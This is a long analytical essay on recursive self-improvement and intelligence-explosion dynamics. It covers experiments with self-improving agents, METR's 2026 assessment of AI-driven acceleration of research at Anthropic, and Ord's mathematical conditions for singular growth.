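In the main run the outer agent was always Weco's own, so Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate "ignition test" of how well the new agent could improve agents. They put the step-47 agent in the outer role for 50 steps and compared it with Weco's agent from the same starting point. Over three runs each, the new agent reached an average of 0.780 and Weco's agent 0.782. The new agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs are too few to tell whether it was really faster.

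It is a considerable achievement for an automatically improved agent to do the job of one that engineers spent two years developing. But a loop accelerates only if the new agent does the job better, and this experiment showed no clear sign of that. Both sets of runs also ended close to the 0.778 of the main run, so they were probably approaching a limit on how much a better scaffold can improve this model's performance on these tasks.

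### Changing the data and the weights

If a fixed model limits how far a system can improve, the natural next step is to let the system change the model. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaRSI-v1, which can create training data, edit the scaffold and adjust the model's weights through a limited form of training. The same model does all the proposing and planning, so the system can't simply learn from a stronger one.

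Tan and colleagues tried it on an open model with 35 billion parameters. One round raised the average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points. With the same budget, changing only the scaffold added the most, 6.6 points, while changing only the weights added 3.9 and changing only the data added 2.8. The three kinds of change seem to help one another.

After each round, MetaRSI-v1 also revises its method of choosing changes. To find out whether this helped, Tan and colleagues made two copies of the system at the end of the first round and improved one with the original method and the other with the revised method. The original method added 4.9 points and the revised method added 7.2. This is the clearest case so far in which an improved system made larger improvements than its predecessor from the same starting point. However, the comparison leaves out the resources used to revise the method,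 which had a separate budget.

The gains still shrank. By the fifth round, the revised improver added only 1.4 points and the original 0.7. On average, each gain was about 58% as large as the one before with the revised improver, and about 52% with the original. If we treat these percentages as rough values of k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reaction, improving the improver raised k from 0.52 to 0.58, but an explosion needs a value above 1. If the gains kept shrinking at the same rate, the revised improver would add only about two more points in total, however many rounds it ran.

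Part of the slowdown may come from the tests, since no score can exceed 100%. When Tan and colleagues ran a version without weight changes on six leading models, the average gains in three rounds were 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points, but the average score had reached 91.3% by then. The ceiling is a weaker explanation for the open model, whose average rose only from about 40% to 66%.

Tan and colleagues offer another explanation. They call a loop like theirs a "closed amplifier" because it can make better use of the knowledge already in the model but cannot add to it. New information has to come from outside, for example from a document, an experiment or a program that checks answers.

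Such checks can help a system improve greatly. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind trained programs for Go and chess to a superhuman level by having them play against themselves. The only outside information was the rules of the game, which determine who won. But people had designed the learning algorithm, and it never changed. Few subjects have such an easy and reliable check. In a survey of 45 self-improving systems, Tan and colleagues found that 69% rely on a target that a machine can check automatically.

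Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, expect self-improvement to take several forms. AI could write better code. It could also select or create better training data for its successors, which they think is plausibly already happening. A model that spends a long time on a problem can produce a better answer than it would give immediately, and its successor can learn from that answer. They also discuss large groups of agents as a separate route to superintelligence that might develop alongside recursive improvement.

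The evidence that groups of agents improve faster than single agents is weak so far. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which agents that learned from one another did not consistently do better than agents that learned alone with the same resources. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to level off eventually, but say nobody knows when, because the automation of AI research has just begun.

### A small explosion or a bounded search

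These programs can be read as small-scale working examples of Good's mechanism, or as searches for the best way to use a model that somebody else built. Which reading fits depends partly on what each program can change.

| System | What may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver's code | The model and the scoring |
| Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines | The agent's scaffold | The model, the rules for choosing parents and the benchmarks |
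| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a chosen problem, including Gemini's training code | The scoring program and, during a search, the models |
| autoresearch | The training code of a separate model | The agent that edits the code, and the score it tries to improve |
| Hyperagents | The scaffold and the procedure for proposing changes | The model, the tasks and the rules for choosing parents |
| AIDE² | The inner agent's scaffold | Both models, the scoring and, in the main run, the outer agent |
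| MetaRSI-v1 | Data, scaffold, weights and the method of choosing changes | The final tests and the agent that revises the method |

The most important results for the first reading are those that measure how well a program makes improvements. The DGM's control run, the hyperagents' transfer to a new task and MetaRSI-v1's second round all suggest that a program can become better at making improvements and use that ability in the next round. They are evidence against the view that gains on tasks never carry over to the ability to make improvements. They also give some support to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that more capable designers produce more capable successors.

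But Chalmers's induction also needs each gain to be at least as large as the first, and the multi-round results look more like McDermott's shrinking series. The second reading explains this well. There is a limited number of ways to improve the tools and instructions around a given model, and a good search finds the most valuable ones early. A better improver finds them sooner, which would explain why the experienced hyperagents progressed faster but ended up at nearly the same level as the others.

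Bounded search is therefore the better description of the programs people have built so far. It is less useful for predicting what would happen if the model could also improve. When Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the DGM's SWE-bench run and replaced its model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score rose from 50.0% to 59.5% without any further search. The original simple agent scored only 19.0% with the newer model. The better scaffold therefore added about 40 points with the new model, compared with 30 with the old one, which suggests that a limit found with one model may not hold for the next.

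But people at Anthropic built that newer model, using far more computing power than any of these experiments did. No self-improving program has yet trained a leading model from scratch and then used it to train a better one. AI companies come closest to doing this, since their staff regularly use the current model to help build its replacement.

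## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much an AI company's models help it build better ones. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason. But before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

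### What METR measured

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use, and the computing power used to train models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they also saw scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

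The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark-based scale that Cunningham and colleagues used. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval for this estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly a speed-up, to 2.9. One choice is whether to count unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that only Claude Mythos had jumped ahead and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Adding the newer internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

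When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison with those companies misleading.

All these figures describe "well-specified tasks", where it is clear what counts as success. Anthropic's models already get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. A model can also be less useful than its good scores suggest. METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter studies, includes a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench. So a doubling on AECI does not necessarily mean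 that the models' usefulness is rising twice as fast.

### Other possible causes

METR looked at Anthropic's internal figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in progress. More chips would be the most obvious explanation, but Anthropic had been increasing its training compute for years, and the baseline already includes the resulting progress. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster than before.

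Training compute doesn't include all the chips that matter, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their ideas on. One model that Tadepalli uses to estimate the effect is

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

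If labour and computing power both double, software progress doubles too, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of the extra labour may come from new hires rather than AI. Tadepalli concludes that AI was responsible for less than half of the acceleration. Even if AI caused the rest indirectly, by making extra chips worth buying, a company that couldn't get those chips would not have achieved the same speed-up, however good its AI was.

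*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments by a pseudonymous writer, disputes METR's reading in comments posted after its report. The pace of progress at the frontier had already doubled in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, also linked an earlier acceleration to reasoning models. Progress in Anthropic's models did not accelerate in 2024, but it did in late 2025, by about the same amount. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough then, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's could not also have come from reasoning training, a year later.

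This would also help explain why the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR counted every developer. The baseline for the whole industry includes a period when OpenAI had already sped up, so it is steeper than Anthropic's own. METR partly agrees about the start of the acceleration, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. But it attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls that judgement substantially uncertain.

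The 80% refers only to the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra 1, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2. On Tadepalli's estimate, AI would account for less than 0.5 of the extra 1. Under both estimates AI is speeding up the work, but they differ considerably on how much of the speed-up would remain if the supply of chips grew more slowly.

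### What the redactions hide

Outsiders cannot read some of the material, including the reasons behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed some to avoid helping its competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

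So an outsider can look for the change of pace in public benchmark scores, as nostalgebraist did, but must take METR's word for its cause. Outsiders must also take METR's word that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, treats as one of METR's main results. The missing analysis matters a great deal to Thorstad and other sceptics, who expect bottlenecks to slow progress. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even the researchers at both organisations who saw it remained quite uncertain about it.

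METR has some independence from Anthropic. It is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic did let METR use its models for free. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

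Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it has since proposed publishing figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it allocates compute. It also plans to give evaluators from several organisations the kind of access its own risk assessors have. Publishing these figures regularly would let outsiders follow the trend, but they would still have to rely on the company's data.

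### Lines of code and faster experiments

Anthropic had already published some of its own evidence in *When AI builds itself*. Claude's share of the code merged into the company's software rose from a few per cent before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the engineers' gain in productivity. The figure counts lines of code, so if Claude writes 200 lines where a person would have written 100, measured output doubles even though the program does nothing more. AI also makes it practical to do work that people would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably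 never have assigned someone to it for four years, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

Writing code is also only part of research. In a common economic model, multiplying one input by eight multiplies output by 8^s, where s is the share of output that depends on that input. If coding has a share of one third, eight times as much code gives twice as much research, since 8^(1/3) = 2. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, compared several standard models and found that a researcher's output more than doubles in all of them. The models assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

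Anthropic's training-speed test avoids this problem because it measures a result. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and the new model must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is strong evidence that Claude has become better than people at one kind of AI research, in which somebody else sets the goal and a program can check the result. This doesn't mean Anthropic can train its leading models 52 times as fast, since engineers have already spent years making the code that trains those models efficient.

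Two other tests come closer to measuring the judgement that Salvaggio and many researchers think AI lacks. In one, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, though people chose the problem and the scoring. Their method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

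For the other test, Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, then compared the model's answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. Because the test covered only known mistakes, a model with that score may still have worse judgement overall than the researchers, but the rise over five months suggests that models' judgement is improving too.

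People at Anthropic still decide which problems matter and when to abandon an approach. METR similarly found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

### Asking people how much AI helps them

Companies often estimate the benefit by asking their staff. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The question covered only projects they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

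METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 that gives good reason to distrust such answers. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). But the programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

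AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to today's models. The more lasting result is that skilled people misjudged even whether AI was helping them. Someone who watches an agent write code in a minute may remember that better than the half hour they spent correcting it.

Repeating the trial proved difficult. METR (2026) reported in February that programmers in a follow-up study were holding back tasks they did not want to risk being randomly assigned to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Leaving out the tasks on which AI saves the most time makes the trial underestimate the benefit of AI. As AI becomes more useful, it also becomes harder to find people willing to take part in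 a fair comparison.

Surveys avoid this difficulty, but their answers vary with who is asked and how. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work in March 2026 twice as valuable as it would have been without AI, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. A first look at some respondents' published work also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

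Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and thought the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the possible answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence about what the model could not do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends having an outside party run such surveys and giving the most weight to employees who understand exactly what kind of speed-up the question refers to.

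That distinction matters because a company's progress speeds up much less than its researchers' work does. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, worked backwards from the overall doubling. Her reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) has three steps.

Capabilities improve through more training compute and better software. If each used to provide half of the progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If software used to provide two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

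Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates the help they are getting now at tenfold.

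This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff have informally reported. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, though it may be partly a coincidence. The first estimate assumes that the supply of chips for experiments did not grow unusually fast, which Tadepalli disputes. If experiments had 2.25 times as many chips as under the old trend, a threefold rise in software progress would require only four times the labour. The twelvefold figure is a self-report of the kind that METR's trial showed to be unreliable.

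### Discoveries outside the company

If AI speeds up research, it should also speed up discoveries that anyone can count. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to check whether the pace changed around January 2026. They counted discoveries whether or not anyone had credited AI, because an announcement that AI helped doesn't show whether the total number of discoveries is rising faster.

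Computer security accelerated sharply. People reported 6 weaknesses in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in all of 2025, and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. AI clearly found 18 of the 39. The number of weaknesses that attackers exploited rose much less, and in general the more serious categories accelerated less than the minor ones.

In mathematics, the study found some acceleration but no good way to measure it. Monthly submissions of papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July 2026, which shows only that people were writing more papers. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists. AI systems solved many more open problems that autumn, so the acceleration is now much clearer than it was in August.

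The study found no clear change in any of seven records for algorithms, the field most relevant to an intelligence explosion. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, was still gaining about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware, as it had since 2013. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. The record time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but the five contributions credited to AI account for only a small share of the reduction.

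Cunningham and Rush called this a puzzle, since simple AI systems had already set records on several optimisation problems. Perhaps people had spent far more on using AI to look for security flaws than to improve chess programs. People may also have already solved the easy problems in areas they had worked on for years. Companies may keep their best discoveries about AI to themselves. Anthropic has limited how much its public models will help develop leading AI systems, so entrants in public competitions may not benefit from everything the models can do.

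The other leading companies have published examples rather than overall measurements. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model started and monitored the training of a small helper model, which guesses the next words so that the large model can produce text faster. The resulting improvements made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Both examples contribute to the feedback loop, but companies choose which successes to announce, and neither figure can be converted into a rate of progress.

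*My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment, guesses that Anthropic's engineers gain more from AI than OpenAI's, and that Google DeepMind's engineers gain much less unless they use Anthropic's models. It estimates that AI speeds up engineering about 1.6 times but AI progress only about 1.15 times. METR's later estimate for Anthropic is much higher. Nobody has had access to OpenAI or Google DeepMind comparable to METR's access to Anthropic, so it is not known whether Anthropic is typical.

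### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic has defined in advance how much acceleration it would regard as a warning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of rules for deciding which precautions its models require. As Cotra summarises the version that took effect in July 2026, the company crosses a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress" if two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
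- AI's contribution is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also described an overall factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

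In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment together with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had probably already met it.

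These positions are closer than they sound. Nobody can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.03 when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so whether Anthropic has passed the threshold depends partly on how it treats the uncertainty. It also depends on the baseline. The policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much, and METR acknowledged that its comparison period might have been unusually slow. A faster baseline would lower the ratio. However, the policy counts acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed, and by November Anthropic was telling investors to expect it. Cotra's conclusion seems right under the policy's wording, provided that AI is the main cause of the acceleration.

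### From a faster pace to a feedback loop

Anthropic's evidence shows that AI now helps AI research substantially. But an intelligence explosion also requires each gain to make the next one larger. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates these two claims by dividing the feedback loop into stages. More capable models provide more research labour, which increases total research effort, which in turn produces more capable models.

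Davidson thinks METR's findings are good evidence that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour. He also sees some evidence about the second stage, because extra labour alone could not have doubled the pace of research if a shortage of chips held it back as severely as some economists have suggested. That inference is weaker if Tadepalli is right that experiments received more chips at the same time. Davidson raised his estimate for the third stage only a little. He considers the findings a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, and a moderate reason to expect an explosion afterwards.

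Because easy improvements run out, as Cotra points out, a faster pace could be sustained without becoming an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that software efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year. At twice that pace, efficiency would rise ninefold a year, and sustaining it would require research effort to rise ninefold a year too. If staff and chips still provided only a threefold increase, the help from AI would have to triple every year. Each new model would then be more useful to its makers than the last, but the extra help would only make up for the harder problems, and progress would stay at the doubled rate.

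For progress to keep accelerating, AI's help would have to grow faster than that. Cotra points out that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's scores so far as rising in a roughly straight line both before and after the break in late 2025, about twice as steeply after it. A single improvement in how Anthropic does research, whether from coding agents or a new training method, would produce one such change of slope.

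## Whether present measurements can reveal a coming explosion

For years, growth that will explode can look almost the same as growth that won't. In the economists' example, dA/dt = kA^p, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. With the returns exponent p at 0.9, 1 and 1.1, A is about 2.59, 2.72 and 2.87 after one year, and about 58, 148 and 1,024 after five. Only the curve with p = 1.1 has a vertical asymptote, in year ten.

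After one year the highest value is 11% above the lowest, so telling the curves apart would require measuring A to within about 5%. No measure of AI capability is that accurate. The best known is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes in about half of its attempts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom. In the example, the fastest curve isn't twelve times as high as the slowest until it is almost halfway to its asymptote.

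Growth rates are easier to measure than levels, because an error that multiplies every score by the same amount doesn't affect them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human completion times could raise or lower METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which the analysis didn't test.

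With p at 1.1 or 0.9, the growth rate changes by only about 7% each time A doubles, and a 10% error could hide that. If A rises tenfold, the growth rate goes up by 26% with the higher exponent and down by 21% with the lower. That change is easier to detect, but a tenfold rise takes about two years even if software efficiency triples every year. A strong explosion would show up sooner, because with p at 1.5 the growth rate would more than triple over the same tenfold rise. Detection is hardest when p is near the threshold, and some of the economists' estimates are close to it.

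Several patterns can also fit a short record equally well. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's scores and finds that a jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matches the data quite well. METR instead interprets the data as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with no separate jump. The difference matters for predictions because a single jump may not happen again.

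### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

Better data would settle the value of p, but p decides the outcome only if growth follows a power law. Ord dropped that assumption in his August 2026 paper. He wrote the equation as dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function, and asked which functions produce a vertical asymptote.

Growth is super-exponential if f(A)/A, the growth rate, eventually passes every fixed level as A rises. To find out whether there is also an asymptote, one adds up the time that each small gain takes. A gain of dA takes dA/f(A), so the time needed to go from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

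t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, A passes every level before the date t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He adds that f must stay above zero at every level, since otherwise growth would stop. In the example with p at 1.1, the integral is exactly 10, which gives the ten years. With p at 1, the integral is infinite.

For power laws, all super-exponential growth has an asymptote. That isn't true in general. Ord's main counterexample is

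dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate here is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But A is still finite at every date, because the time needed to reach level A grows like log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. If A starts at 10 and time is in years, A is about 520 after one year, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three.

Such an equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same form, since he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord considers it a narrow case, because a slightly faster function, A(log A)², does have an asymptote, and a little duplicated effort could make growth slower than super-exponential. He would have treated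 this kind of growth as a minor case if continuous equations were the right model.

### Generation time

A laboratory can't use a new model until the model is finished, so real improvement comes in steps. Ord shows that these steps change the result a great deal.

If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, then in continuous time A reaches infinity after one year. If the gain instead arrives once a year, so that A² is added to A each year, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and then about 3.3 million. It grows far faster than any exponential, but A is finite at every date because only finitely many steps have occurred by then. No choice of f can produce an asymptote if each step takes a fixed time.

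The generation time is the length of one full round of the loop, whereas most charts of AI progress use the doubling time. In the sequence above, every round takes a year. The first round doubles A, and the fifth multiplies it by about 1,800, equivalent to doubling every 34 days. The doubling time approaches zero while the generation time stays the same. A shrinking doubling time is therefore a sign of super-exponential growth, but not of an asymptote.

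Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. If the nth round takes time Tₙ, growth is singular if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... adds up to a finite total, and
- capability rises without bound as the rounds continue.

An explosion requires that the times of the rounds have a finite total and that capability have no ceiling. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so capability is still finite then, however large the gain in each round. If capability has a ceiling, even infinitely many rounds won't take it past that ceiling. Together the two conditions are sufficient, because all the rounds are over by a finite date and take capability past every level.

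The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described the simplest case of an explosion in 1985, before Chalmers and Yudkowsky used similar examples. If AIs do the research that keeps Moore's law going, and they run on the computers they design, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ... = 4 years.

Moravec found that the total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double with each generation. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the first four rounds take 2, 1/2, 2/9 and 1/8 years, and the whole series adds up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the first four rounds take 2, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 years, and the total grows without limit. The threshold for a finite total is just above this second case. Both models ignore the same practical obstacles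 as Yudkowsky's calculation.

Ord also describes two imaginary loops that show how little separates the two kinds of growth. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, it takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop reaches an asymptote, after about 100 years. The first million rounds take about 14.4 years in the first loop and 13.5 in the second, so their timing would be hard to tell apart. By then the second loop has added only about 14 to A, while A in the first is too large to write down. For anyone worried about powerful AI, the first loop is much more worrying, even though it never becomes singular.

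Whether growth has an asymptote is therefore a separate question from whether it is dangerous, and Chalmers's core sense of "singularity" doesn't require an asymptote. Ord similarly points out that if AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress without changing the shape of the curve.

He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can redesign its own scaffold in seconds, but better initial training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fast loops change only a small part of what makes AI better, so they soon run out of improvements unless the slower parts change too. The experiments with self-improving scaffolds fit that description.

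If each round multiplies capability by about the same factor, Ord expects growth to go through four phases. It starts as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI shortens the rounds, growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually levels off. An acceleration like the one at Anthropic could be the start of the second phase, but measuring it would not show how fast the third phase will be.

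### How the choice of scale changes the curve

Whether AI progress is super-exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. If a measure of progress grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. Chess ratings, for example, rise linearly when the odds of winning rise exponentially. If the measure grows super-exponentially, its logarithm may grow only exponentially.

An asymptote doesn't depend on the scale in this way. If A passes every finite level by some date, so does log A. Ord's threshold for singular growth is therefore the same on any two scales that rise without limit together. Unfortunately, this makes the question about infinity easier to pose than the practical question of how sharply capability will rise over the next few years.

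*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the two most popular measures of AI capability show essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises roughly in a straight line, while METR's time horizon rises exponentially. On METR's earlier set of tasks, the time horizon roughly doubled with each additional 6 percentage points of tasks solved. Taking the horizon as a direct measure of capability would oddly imply that the update from Claude Opus 4.5, at 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes, was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined.

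Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that extra length hardly makes a task harder for AI when the task takes people between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A series of models that improved at a steady rate would get through the easier range quickly, and the graph would show an acceleration followed by a slowdown.

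This could affect the measured acceleration of 2024, which several people have compared with Anthropic's. Epoch AI found that acceleration on three measures, mostly covering programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The essay on axes offers another explanation: in 2024, researchers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tests did, which would make steady improvement look like acceleration. The essay calls this explanation consistent with the data but far from proven, and reasoning models may well have caused a real acceleration too.

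Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures. If a machine fails once every 1,000 hours, the figure is 1,000 hours, and if it never fails, the figure is infinite. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. In a simplified model, suppose an AI agent has a 0.1% chance of ruining a task for each minute the task would take a human. It then has a 50% chance of finishing a task that would take a human about 690 minutes. Halving the error rate doubles that length, and eliminating errors makes it infinite.

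An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, at any length. The system might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. The infinity would come from the choice of scale, as it does on Hutter's chess scale, where a perfect player scores infinity. Similarly, the first equations for a black hole contained an infinity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates.

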